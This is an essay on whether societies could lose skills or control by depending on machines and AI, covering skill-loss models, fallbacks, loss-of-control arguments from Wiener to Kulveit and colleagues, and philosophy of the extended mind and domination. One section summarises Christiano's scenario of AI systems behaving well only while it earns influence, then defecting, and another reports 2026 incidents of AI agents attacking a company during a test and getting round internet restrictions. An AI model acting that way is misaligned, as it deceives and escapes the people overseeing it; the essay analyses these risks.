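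None of the values in the run was measured. Park and colleagues did estimate rates of forgetting from real studies, but each estimate rests on a single result. The students in Bastani's trial scored 17 per cent lower after four sessions, which gives 0.047 per session. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell by 21 per cent in twelve weeks, which gives 0.02 per week. The pilots' rate of 0.002 per month comes from a 38 per cent failure rate, which appears to refer to 6 of the 16 pilots in Casner's simulator. None of these results is a clean measure of forgetting. The baseline value of 0.03 per step matches none of the fitted rates, and a step in the model has no specified length.

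A better test used mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. The model fitted the scores closely with only three adjustable numbers. But scores can fall for many reasons, and a good fit to a gradual decline can't confirm the model's prediction of a sudden collapse, which none of these countries has had.

The claim that dependence is nearly irreversible combines two ideas. While the AI is available, people who have lost their skill have little reason to practise, since the machine does the job better and everyone else uses it. Butler's weaving workshops were in a similar position. If the AI disappears, people have to practise, and the only obstacle is that they learn slowly. According to the first equation, people who delegate nothing take about 92 steps to go from no skill to half of full skill, about four times the 23 steps it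 takes to lose half of full skill by delegating everything.

The paper predicts a much slower recovery. Its supplement gives about 2,000 steps for the same recovery, which doesn't follow from the equation, and its discussion warns that a society that delegates for ten years would need centuries to recover. The accountants needed about two years to make clear progress after seven years of automation, but they had old files, law books and consultants who still understood the work, which the model mostly leaves out. A society that had lost all such people and records would be far worse off.

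### How much practice is enough?

Park and colleagues recommend that people do a fifth of their tasks without AI, which they say preserves most of people's ability. Their own results, which are for an AI with an ability of 0.9 that is unavailable 5 per cent of the time, don't support this.

| Share of tasks done without AI | Final skill |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
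| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

With 20 per cent practice, people end up with 92 per cent more skill than they would have without it, but still less than a third of full skill. They started at about 0.8, so they have lost more than half of what they had. Even 40 per cent practice doesn't prevent a large loss.

Breakdowns help people's skills because they give people practice. In another set of simulations, people whose AI never failed ended with a skill of 0.127, while those who lost it a quarter of the time ended with 0.346. A hospital can give its staff the same practice without random failures by planning days without AI, when somebody can supervise. Park and colleagues put the loss of productivity on such days at about 20 per cent, so one day in five would reduce a week's output by about 4 per cent.

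A firm that maintains a fallback when its rivals don't will have slightly higher costs every week and will benefit only when something breaks. That makes fallbacks easy to cut, so the demand for them often comes from a regulator, an army or a government.

The US Federal Aviation Administration issued alerts in 2013 and 2017 encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload is low, but airlines can ignore these recommendations. Hand-flying best suits the quiet parts of a flight because it gives the other pilot more to watch. Navigating without the computer may be more useful to practise, since the pilots in Casner's study flew well by hand but navigated badly without it. Airlines could have pilots practise navigation in a simulator, but simulator time is expensive and keeps pilots away from paying flights.

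The US Naval Academy went back to teaching celestial navigation in 2015, after about a decade without it, because an enemy might jam or hack satellite navigation. With a sextant, a clear sky and a visible horizon, a good navigator can find a ship's position to within a mile or two, which is enough to cross an ocean but not to enter a harbour in fog. The skill had survived because international rules still required merchant ship officers to learn it. But the academy's new course lasted only a few hours. An officer who takes it once and then follows a satellite display for ten years will probably remember that the method exists, but may not be able to use it.

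Sweden has tried to keep cash as a fallback that ordinary people can use. In November 2024 the government began sending every household a brochure on how to prepare for a crisis or war. It advises people to keep enough cash for at least a week and to use cash now and then. Regular use matters because Swedes make only about one in ten of their shop purchases with cash. If they stop altogether, shops will have no reason to keep change in the till, and banks will have no reason to supply it. Keeping cash in use costs money, since somebody has to transport, count and guard it, and savers earn no interest on the cash they keep at home.

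Swedish shops have also generally been free to refuse cash. In December 2024 a government inquiry proposed requiring sellers of essential goods such as food and medicine to accept it. That requirement may not be enough if the till needs a network. In July 2021 a cyberattack on a software supplier disabled the tills at the supermarket chain Coop. Coop closed most of its roughly 800 Swedish shops, and even customers with cash couldn't buy food there.

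## Could a whole society lose control through dependence?

A supermarket whose tills fail can reopen once somebody repairs them. Since 1960, several writers have asked what would happen if a whole society relied on machines that nobody could correct in time or stop without serious harm.

### Machines too fast to correct

Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that a machine can do more than its makers put into it, and so may not always remain under their control. Many people in the 1950s assumed otherwise, but he thought checkers programs had already proved them wrong. Such a program reviewed its past games and changed how much weight it gave each feature of the board. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had written it.

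Wiener worried more about delay than about losing at checkers, which does no harm. People may be able to work out what a machine is doing, but that doesn't help if the machine finishes the job first. He imagined a factory instructed to make as many bottles as possible, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped it.

Suppose the factory makes £1,000 worth of bottles a day that nobody will buy. An owner who counts his stock every evening loses £1,000 before he notices, and one who notices after six months loses about £180,000. If either owner installs machines that work ten times faster, he has to notice ten times sooner to keep his losses the same.

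The owner has an off switch and the right to use it, but he doesn't know that he should. Wiener compared people in this position to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because he can't feel where his limbs are. Turing's idea of turning off the power "at strategic moments" has the same weakness, since somebody has to recognise those moments.

Wiener also compared intelligent machines to slaves. An owner wants his slave to be both clever and obedient, but Wiener thought nobody could be completely both, and that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a duller Roman master. This argument is weaker. The Roman may well have followed advice he couldn't judge, but he could also have sold the slave, just as a client who can't follow her lawyer's reasoning can hire another.

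### Purposes that change to suit the machinery

The owner of the bottle factory still knows what he wants, but the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that large technical systems also change people's aims. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he called this "reverse adaptation" and defined it as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means".

One of his examples comes from American schools. Computers marked the college entrance tests, so the tests measured only what a student could show by filling in squares with a pencil. An official of the testing organisation said teachers were warning that they would stop requiring writing if the tests didn't include it. The schools' goal was shifting from teaching pupils to write well to getting them to do well on the test.

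Winner thought large organisations also try to control the people who are supposed to set their aims. They can't leave supplies, sales or regulation to chance, so they buy suppliers, sign long contracts and lobby the agencies that regulate them. An organisation that has finished its original job looks for another. After the moon landings, NASA proposed a space shuttle, missions to other planets and colonies in space. According to Winner, the basic argument for these projects was always that the country shouldn't break up the team.

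People still want things and make decisions at every stage of such systems, and he didn't claim otherwise. But he suggested that if society considers an organisation important, it will support a project the organisation needs to survive, whatever the project's value. NASA's history only partly supports this. The agency got its shuttle, but its share of federal spending fell from over 4 per cent in the mid-1960s to about 1 per cent ten years later.

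A change of aims isn't always a loss. Nobody wanted to telephone a sister in Australia before telephones existed. The school tests are troubling because teachers could compare the new aim with the old one and see what pupils were losing. If everyone had forgotten the old aim, reverse adaptation would be much harder to detect.

### Drifting past the off switch

The best-known version of the argument comes from Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician known as the Unabomber, who murdered three people and wounded many others with bombs over 17 years. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, found it quoted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) describes being troubled by the long quotation before he turned the page and learned who had written it. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely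 injured a friend of Joy's.

Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage. Anyone can check its reasoning, and Kaczynski's murders are not evidence for or against it.

Kaczynski assumes that machines can do everything better than people. In his scenario, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, while society grows so complex that nobody can make the decisions that keep it running. Turning the machines off would then "amount to suicide", so people have to accept whatever the machines decide, even though nobody handed over power and no machine seized it.

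The early steps of Kaczynski's argument are plausible, but his conclusion doesn't follow from them. A city can't do without a water supply, yet its council can dismiss the managers, change the supplier or order lower prices. People who can't live without machines may still be able to replace one machine with another, or give it different instructions. For his conclusion to hold, they would have to lose those powers too. That could happen if one company supplied everything, or if nobody could tell good results from bad, but dependence alone doesn't show that it would.

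Kaczynski also considers what happens if people do keep control of the machines. He expects a small elite to hold that control, and everyone else to become superfluous because nobody needs their work. A ruthless elite might kill them, while a kind one might keep them healthy and occupied, like domestic animals. This half of the passage seems harder to answer to me, because it could happen without anybody losing control of a machine.

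The computer designer Danny Hillis told Joy that the changes he worried about would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis was talking about people merging with robots, but his reply would apply to dependence too. He is probably right, but this is not very comforting, because Forster's Vashti also got used to the sighs in her symphonies. Joy also quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robot industries in a completely free market to bid up the price of energy and space until people couldn't afford to live. Moravec thought governments could prevent this for a long time by taxing the robots' output and using the money to support people.

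Joy wanted researchers to give up some work on technologies that can copy themselves. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, answered that these technologies were inevitable, and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead. Oversight makes sense only if people can still change what happens, so Kurzweil presumably meant that the technologies would arrive in some form, but that people could still influence how soon they arrive and what they are allowed to do.

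### Getting what you measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano provides the argument that Kaczynski's last step lacks by explaining how people might become unable to tell good results from bad. He points out that a machine can learn by trial and error to reach any goal that is easy to measure, while progress toward goals that are hard to measure lags.

Suppose a city has 10,000 burglaries a year and victims report half of them. If the police prevent 2,000 burglaries, reports fall from 5,000 to 4,000. Reports also fall to 4,000 if the police prevent none but make reporting so tedious that only 40 per cent of victims bother. A system that learns to reduce reports will use whichever method is easier.

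People can correct this by choosing a better measure, such as by surveying residents about burglaries they never reported. Christiano expects such corrections to work for a while, until finding bad measures becomes too hard for people. They then give that job to machines as well, and those machines pursue some measurable goal of their own. Investors in very profitable companies may try to use the money to change the world, while advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals.

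He calls this "going out with a whimper". He also describes a sudden ending, in which some AI systems seek influence for themselves. They behave well as long as good behaviour earns them more influence. Once society can no longer recover from many of them failing together, they have less reason to cooperate, and a war or cyberattack could set off the collapse. In a quieter version, military leaders give an order and nothing happens. One reader objected that the robot armies in these stories are easy to miss. The objection is reasonable, because people who discovered that they had lost control would presumably try to take it back by force.

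In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. He said they couldn't undo this because they would have no other way to get the work done and because the system would be powerful enough to stop them. Only the first reason is about dependence. A society might depend in this way on perfectly obedient machines, but it could then still go back if it was willing to accept the losses.

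### Who will bother to learn?

Dependence would be most harmful if nobody remembered how to do the work. In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell calls this enfeeblement. He points out that civilisation has survived until now only because each generation learned it from the last, and he estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years on learning and teaching. If machines can store the knowledge and use it, people no longer have a practical reason to learn it.

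Russell compares this to a tragedy of the commons. A student who spends seven years learning medicine gains little if a machine diagnoses patients better than she ever will. Everyone benefits when some people understand medicine, but that gives her little reason to study it herself. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes enfeeblement as a systemic risk, meaning that it can arise even if no single AI system behaves badly.

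This seems more preventable than Russell's comparison suggests. A society needs only enough people who understand medicine to check the machines and teach others. If a country of 60 million paid one person in a thousand to keep up a skill, it would have 60,000 experts. People also learn some things for pleasure. Millions still play chess, though computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s. But few people will study the tax treatment of depreciation for pleasure. The mathematical model of lost skill, though speculative, also suggests that a little regular practice may not preserve much.

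### Institutions that no longer need people

A society could prevent enfeeblement completely and still lose control. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) are more concerned that institutions will stop needing people than that people will depend on machines.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. One reason is that people steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Another is that these institutions can't run without human work and cooperation, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. Kulveit and colleagues think this need for people may matter more than steering, and that it is easy to overlook because it has always been there. If AI does the work, the need disappears, and people's ability to steer weakens too, since a strike achieves nothing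 when the employer can replace everyone.

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American economic output, and about 60 per cent of output is paid to labour. Firms make what people want because people have wages to spend. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms into replacing workers, much as it pushed Butler's workshops into buying power looms. Software is also cheap to copy, and employers don't have to pay it a minimum wage. People may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, and the resulting shortage of trained workers would give employers another reason to use AI.

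In the milder outcome, people grow richer but steadily lose influence over what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, as Moravec feared, and people struggle to afford necessities in a country that looks prosperous.

Culture has depended on people to spread ideas, so an idea that ruins its believers tends to die out with them, which limits the harm it can do. But if AI systems write and recommend most of what people read, and increasingly communicate with each other, an idea might spread without any human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, later models learned from the posts, and even models from other companies will now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The example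 is suggestive, but Sydney spread because people found it fascinating, so it still needed a human audience.

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and keep order. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler who mistreats soldiers' families risks a coup. Automated weapons and surveillance would remove both restraints if they obeyed the ruler.

### Living on oil

Some governments already live mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxes from their citizens. Political scientists call their countries rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues use these states to show how a government that needs its people less is freer to ignore them.

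Imagine two countries whose governments each receive $60 billion a year. Both are considering closing half their secondary schools, which would save $3 billion a year but eventually reduce the tax they collect from people's work by a tenth.

| Yearly amounts, in billions of dollars | Country that lives on taxes | Country that lives on oil |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from people's work | 60 | 6 |
| Revenue from oil | 0 | 54 |
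| Saved by closing the schools | 3 | 3 |
| Tax lost as a result | 6 | 0.6 |
| Effect on the budget | −3 | +2.4 |

The government funded by taxes loses money by closing the schools, so it would keep them open even if it cared nothing for children, whereas the oil government gains money by closing them. The oil government also has less to fear from a general strike. As long as the oil kept flowing, a strike would cost it only $0.5 billion a month in lost tax, compared with $5 billion for the tax-funded government. If AI companies came to pay nine tenths of the taxes in the tax-funded country, its government would have the same financial incentives as the oil government.

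A budget doesn't determine what a government does, however. Several Gulf monarchies spend heavily on schools and hospitals for their citizens, partly to keep them loyal. Norway found oil in 1969 and remains a democracy. Researchers also disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. Michael Ross argued in 2001 that it does, but a 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over two centuries and found no such effect. Many oil states may have been undemocratic for other reasons.

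Norway is an encouraging example because it already had strong democratic institutions when the oil money arrived, and many countries that now use AI have them too. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to work as nurses, soldiers and tax inspectors. A government that could automate those jobs would need its citizens less than any oil state does, so comparing AI to oil may understate the danger.

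### One loss leads to another

If people lost their wages, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would move the problem from the economy to the state, because people would then depend on payments from a government that no longer needed their taxes. A worker who disagrees with her employer can threaten to leave, but someone who lives on state payments has no work to withhold.

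The same difficulty arises if people ask the state to protect their culture from manipulation by AI. A government that can decide what AI may tell voters can influence how they vote. Companies can use their profits to lobby for weaker rules and to advertise AI as harmless. This increases their profits further, and all of this can happen without anyone planning it.

But influence can also run in the opposite direction. Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to shape laws and public attitudes. Many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily, banned the advertising and banned smoking in restaurants, despite the industry's opposition. That took decades and happened while governments still depended on voters who worked, but it does show that losses in one area needn't spread to the others. Kulveit and colleagues explain why harmful influence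 might win, but they don't measure how strong each effect is.

### Votes, property and good advice

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people keep their votes, elections could come to matter less. Politicians might rely on AI to draft laws that few people understand, and the police might use it to stop protests before they start.

Pensioners are a good test of this reply. Most of them do no paid work and couldn't win a strike, yet governments in many democracies are anxious to please them because they vote. Votes can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners also have allies among workers, who have parents and expect to grow old themselves. If nobody worked, those allies would need protection too.

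Property might also protect people, since anyone who owns shares in AI companies would profit as the companies grew, but owners can still lose power if other wealth grows faster. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. If ordinary people's savings grow by 5 per cent a year and AI businesses by 15 per cent, and the two start out equal, people will be more than two and a half times richer after twenty years, but their share of the total will have fallen from half to about 14 per cent.

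However, the aristocrats lost their power to other people. Their example shows that owners can lose power if they own the wrong things, which is a reason to spread the ownership of AI companies widely. It doesn't show that people as a whole would lose power to machines, which legally own nothing. That would require owners to lose control of what they own, as Christiano's investors do.

The objection I find hardest to dismiss is that well-behaved AI could warn people and help them respond. Christiano says he is describing what happens if researchers fail to make AI do what its users intend. Kulveit and colleagues think their scenario could happen even if researchers succeed, because society as a whole could gradually lose control while each system faithfully served its own user. Similarly, an honest adviser would have told each of Butler's weavers to buy the power loom, even if the weavers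 all came to depend on it as a result.

But the weavers could also have asked their advisers to negotiate an agreement among the weavers. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates to represent people's interests, and better tools for forecasting and bargaining. If these worked well, much of the drift might stop. The disagreement is partly about timing, because people would have to start using these tools while they still had something to bargain with.

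### How fast is it happening?

Slow adoption would give people more time. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that rate, it would take nearly five more years to reach half. Large companies are moving faster. McKinsey (2026) found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 per cent.

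These figures don't measure how much control firms have given to AI, which matters most here. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write its adverts counts as a firm using AI, and so does a bank that lets AI decide who gets a loan. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, as well as labour's share of national income. Labour's share has stayed near 60 per cent in the United States for about a century, so wages as a whole had not collapsed when they wrote. Their scenario is meant to be gradual, so slow change doesn't count against it, but it does leave time to collect better figures.

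*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose power. Progress could stop by accident if a weakened society could no longer run the chip factories and power stations that AI needs. People could also pause it on purpose, as two leading developers briefly did in 2026.

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, during a test. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. In September, after another agent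 got round restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for October.

The pauses show that these companies could still stop some of their work, so AI progress is not inevitable at every moment. OpenAI lost time and at least one product launch because of them, while its competitors carried on. Anthropic released a new model two days after OpenAI's September incident, and Google announced one the following week.

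But the pauses mostly affected training, testing and unreleased models, which customers don't yet rely on. Kaczynski was writing about machines that keep a society running, and stopping those would be far more disruptive. Italy's early ban on ChatGPT came closer to testing whether a society can stop machines it relies on.

Competition also makes a company less likely to pause for long on its own. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped a promise to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to coordinate the pace of their work, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs companies, the more reason they have to evade it, and countries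 that obey it may fall behind those that don't. A shared pause would at least spare each company the fear of losing customers to the others, if each could check that the others had stopped.

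## Is it bad to depend on machines?

Almost everyone depends on people whose work they could not do. In rich countries only a few workers in a hundred grow food, and a patient with appendicitis needs a surgeon. Few people find this humiliating. Farmers and surgeons do these jobs far better than others could, which leaves everyone else time for other work, including some that farmers and surgeons need.

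Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that only a beggar chooses to depend chiefly on other people's benevolence. A shopper needs bread, but she doesn't need any one baker to be kind to her, since she pays him and can buy from other bakers. If depending on strangers is harmless under these conditions, depending on a machine should be too. But a single company may supply a machine that has no close substitute.

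### The charge against writing

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who invented writing and promised that it would improve people's memories. King Thamus replies that it will weaken them, because people will rely on writing and stop practising. They will also read a great deal without being taught, and so seem wise while remaining mostly ignorant. Socrates adds that anyone who asks a text what it means only gets the same words again.

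Thamus was probably right about memory, though people often tell this story to show that worries about new technology are silly, since writing turned out so well. Few readers today could recite an epic. But he underrated what people would gain, because a person with books can look up and compare far more than anyone could memorise. So people can lose a skill and still be better off. Even Socrates allows that writing is useful for storing reminders for a forgetful old age.

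Psychologists now call this kind of help cognitive offloading. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) observe that people usually welcome the lighter load and greater reliability, but often also fear for their minds. The success of writing doesn't settle whether depending on the next tool will be good for us. Socrates complained that writing can't answer questions, but a chatbot can. Thamus's complaint that writing makes people seem wise applies more strongly to chatbots than to books, because a student at least had to read a book to sound as if he had understood it.

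### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argue that some aids are part of the user's mind. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including choosing the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. Most people would call the turning thinking if an implant in the player's brain did it, and Clark and Chalmers see no reason to call it something else when it happens on a screen.

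Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she called it to mind. They say Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what Inga's memory does for her. A twin of Otto with an identical brain, but with 51st Street written in his notebook, would walk to 51st Street.

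Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he consults it constantly, can get at it easily and accepts its contents without question. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though they are less sure that this is necessary. They admit that someone could steal the notebook, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain.

The main objection comes from Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*. They suggest that Clark's reasoning would imply that a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They argue that being connected to a thing doesn't make something part of it. A nerve makes a muscle contract without being part of the muscle. They propose that thinking must involve content whose meaning doesn't come from convention. The marks in Otto's notebook name a street only because people have agreed on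 what they mean, whereas Inga's thoughts about trees and rocks need no such agreement. They concede, however, that psychology has no settled theory of what counts as thinking.

In his reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark points out that a single brain cell doesn't think either, yet it belongs to something that does. Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also deny that the original argument commits this fallacy, but they add that the whole system has to take responsibility for what it means. Otto arguably meets this condition, since he wrote the entries and stands by them, while somebody who forwards a chatbot's answer without reading it doesn't.

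Whoever is right, Otto would be lost without his notebook. If Clark and Chalmers are right, taking it away might be worse than theft, since they suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Their argument makes dependence look natural, but it also makes it matter more who controls the aid. Butler's detached limbs had the same problem, since another man might own them. Otto owns his notebook, but a company can rewrite or withdraw an online assistant overnight.

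Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind partly because he trusts it without question. The same kind of trust led the students in the cockpit experiment to follow wrong instructions. So an aid can be part of someone's mind and still be bad for them. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark says that building such hybrid thinking systems is basic human nature. But New Scientist reports that he worries about people who extend their minds into online services that might become unavailable.

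### A kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit would ask whether anyone has the power to take the notebook away. His account of freedom starts from Roman law, under which a slave was unfree even if his master never interfered with him. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) compares a choice to a set of doors. Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, argued that a person is free if the doors are open. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut them if he liked. Otherwise the person gets through only because the doorkeeper lets him.

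Pettit's term for this power is "domination". One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices "with impunity and at will". A friend who locks up an alcoholic's drink at the alcoholic's request doesn't dominate him, because the alcoholic can change the arrangement. Happiness doesn't make the humanoids' patients free. Berlin pointed out that if freedom only meant getting what one wants, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison.

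If a person depends on a machine, it isn't obvious who the master is. Pettit holds that only an agent can dominate, meaning a person or an organised body such as a company. A storm that stops someone from travelling doesn't dominate him, and neither does an illness, though illness may leave him at the mercy of people who do. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) describes an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms can't be masters because they have no will. Sparks and Jayaram think algorithms could even make people freer, by leaving officials less room to follow their whims. But they say people must be able to challenge an algorithm's decisions, such as whether a bank gives them a loan, or the algorithm may simply carry out its makers' will. Hamilton is more worried, because he thinks users have little power over the algorithms or the companies behind them.

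For most existing systems, the owner is a better candidate than the machine for ruling the people who depend on it. The American government deliberately made the civilian signal from its navigation satellites less accurate until May 2000, when it decided to stop. Drivers everywhere benefited but had no say in the decision, and the European Union built its own satellites partly to avoid depending on Washington's goodwill. OpenAI's users were in a similar position when the company withdrew GPT-4o and then restored it for paying users.

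The machine itself might be the ruler if it can pursue aims of its own and nobody can stop it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that a superintelligent AI would enslave people even if it were friendly, because "the pets of kind owners are still pets". A right to overrule the AI wouldn't be enough if nobody could use it in practice. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that legislators can control an independent central bank because they understand enough to change its mandate, and sometimes do.

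The philosopher Morgan Luck disagrees with Sparrow. In Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI*, he says that a friendly super-AI may well be bad, but not because it reduces people's freedom, provided it is the right kind of agent. Such an agent would give people as much freedom as it could while keeping the power to interfere for good reasons. This reply is stronger than it may seem, because a kind slave-owner could turn cruel tomorrow, whereas a machine that could never act badly would hardly be interfering at will. But people would need a way to know that they had built that machine and not a slightly different one. If its idea of a good reason differed from theirs, they could do nothing about it.

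Niko Kolodny has argued that people in such cases resent being placed beneath another person more than they resent any loss of freedom. Pettit (2026) addresses this challenge in *Domination and Subordination*. If Kolodny is right, a machine that nobody regards as a person may give less cause for complaint than its owner does.

### Agents and recipients

A person can be free in Pettit's sense and still do very little. John Danaher, in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency* (2019), argues that automation may make people less able and willing to act as responsible agents. They would become what philosophers call moral patients, beings whose interests count but whom others act on.

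A mother who wants a safer road crossing outside a school might count cars, recruit neighbours and argue with the council for a year. A traffic system that detected the danger and had a crossing installed within a week would protect the children sooner, and most parents would rightly prefer it. Nobody in the neighbourhood would have done anything, though, and if every local problem were solved this way, the neighbours would be well looked after but have no practice in looking after one another.

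One objection is that the mother could spend the year on something else, since washing machines didn't make people passive. This objection holds as long as machines take over only some tasks. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher welcomes the end of paid jobs and suggests that people might exercise their abilities in games and other pursuits they choose for their own sake. The dispute is then about whether a life of such pursuits is enough when nothing important depends on how they turn out.

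*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes an extreme case in which people become "happy slaves" who let an AI decide what they eat, whom they date, what job they do and how they vote. These decisions are very different. Someone who lets a machine choose dinner every night has given up almost nothing, and may have more energy for deciding how to vote.

### Losing the ability to care

Stuart Russell describes enfeeblement mainly as a loss of knowledge. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, thinks the more serious danger is that people will stop being involved with the world and with each other. He treats caring as a set of skills that people have to practise rather than a feeling of affection.

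Suppose a man's brother has stopped phoning. The man has to be open enough to notice and let it bother him, which Rousse calls receptivity. Then he has to put his vague unease into words. He has to commit himself, perhaps by visiting his brother without knowing whether he is welcome. Finally, he has to coordinate with others, for example by agreeing with his sister on who will visit when, and keep his promise. A capable assistant could notice the silence, draft the message, recommend the best day to visit and arrange the dates with the sister's assistant. The brother would get his visit, possibly sooner, but the man would have practised none of these four skills.

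Rousse offers no evidence that these skills fade when people use AI. His claim resembles what Bainbridge said about plant operators, but caring might be more like the pilots' hand-flying, which survived years of neglect. The Claude users who regretted sending messages Claude had written give his claim a little support. Rousse also grants that caring isn't good in itself, since members of a drug cartel care deeply about their business.

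Rousse recommends that designers stop building systems that merely supply whatever people ask for. If a tired man asked for a draft, an assistant that supported care would help him find his own words instead. This is attractive, but it is open to Mill's objection to paternalism. Rousse draws on Brian Christian, who observes that good carers sometimes go against what a person wants now for the sake of what is good for them. Software that withholds the draft does this too, and it would be easier to defend if the man could choose the setting himself.

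### Life in the Culture

The novelist Iain M. Banks imagined people who depend on machines for nearly everything and live well. In the Culture, the society he introduced in *Consider Phlebas* (1987), artificial intelligences called Minds run the spaceships and the artificial worlds where most people live. There is no money and no compulsory work, and people live for centuries in good health. They can leave whenever they like, and when the Culture votes to go to war, a large group that disagrees breaks away.

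Unlike Williamson's humanoids, the Minds let people take risks. In *Look to Windward* (2000), people raft down rivers of lava, and some refuse to keep the backup copy of their minds that would let them survive an accident. A composer in the same novel asks a Mind whether it could write music as good as his. It could, but it compares him to a climber who spends days reaching a summit where others have arrived by aircraft, and for whom the climb is still worth making. In Williamson's story, Gay Underhill gives up the violin because the humanoids play better.

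The climbing example answers Danaher only in part, because a climb matters mainly to the climber. The narrator of *Consider Phlebas* admits that the Culture can't by itself satisfy the desire not to feel useless, so it sets out to improve less fortunate civilisations. In *Why the Culture Wins* (2017), the philosopher Joseph Heath treats this search for meaning as a central problem for people with no practical problems left. The Culture's solution also works only if other societies are worse off.

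Sparrow's complaint about pets is harder to answer. The Culture's citizens can vote and emigrate, which pets can't, but only because the Minds allow it. In *The Player of Games* (1988), machines manoeuvre a champion player into a dangerous mission, partly through blackmail, and he learns its real purpose only when it is over. In *Excession* (1996), the other Minds shun one that reads people's thoughts without permission, so the Minds are kept in check by each other. By Pettit's standard the citizens are dominated, however pleasant their lives. Banks makes a good case that dependence on trustworthy machines needn't be miserable, but he could make the Minds trustworthy by writing them that way, and readers can't learn from the novels how to recognise such machines.

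### Telling harmful dependence from the ordinary kind

These arguments suggest four questions about a system that somebody relies on. The first two are whether the person can leave and whether he can hold the supplier to account, each of which makes Pettit's doorkeeper matter less. The third is whether he can check what the system tells him, which would make automatic trust like Otto's in his notebook safer. The fourth is whether he could survive the system's failure, which would make Clark's worry about online services much smaller.

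The more it would cost a customer to leave, the more a supplier can raise the price. Suppose a shopkeeper pays £1,000 a month for software that runs her orders, and she plans to trade for another two years. A rival offers the same service at the same price, but moving would cost her £24,000. Her supplier could charge up to £2,000 a month before she gained anything by leaving. If moving cost only £1,200, he could charge no more than £1,050. He may never raise the price, but when moving costs £24,000, only his restraint keeps him from doubling it.

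| | Pacemaker | Satellite navigation | Chatbot used for every decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the user leave? | Only at grave risk | Easily, for most drivers | Easily at first, perhaps not after years |
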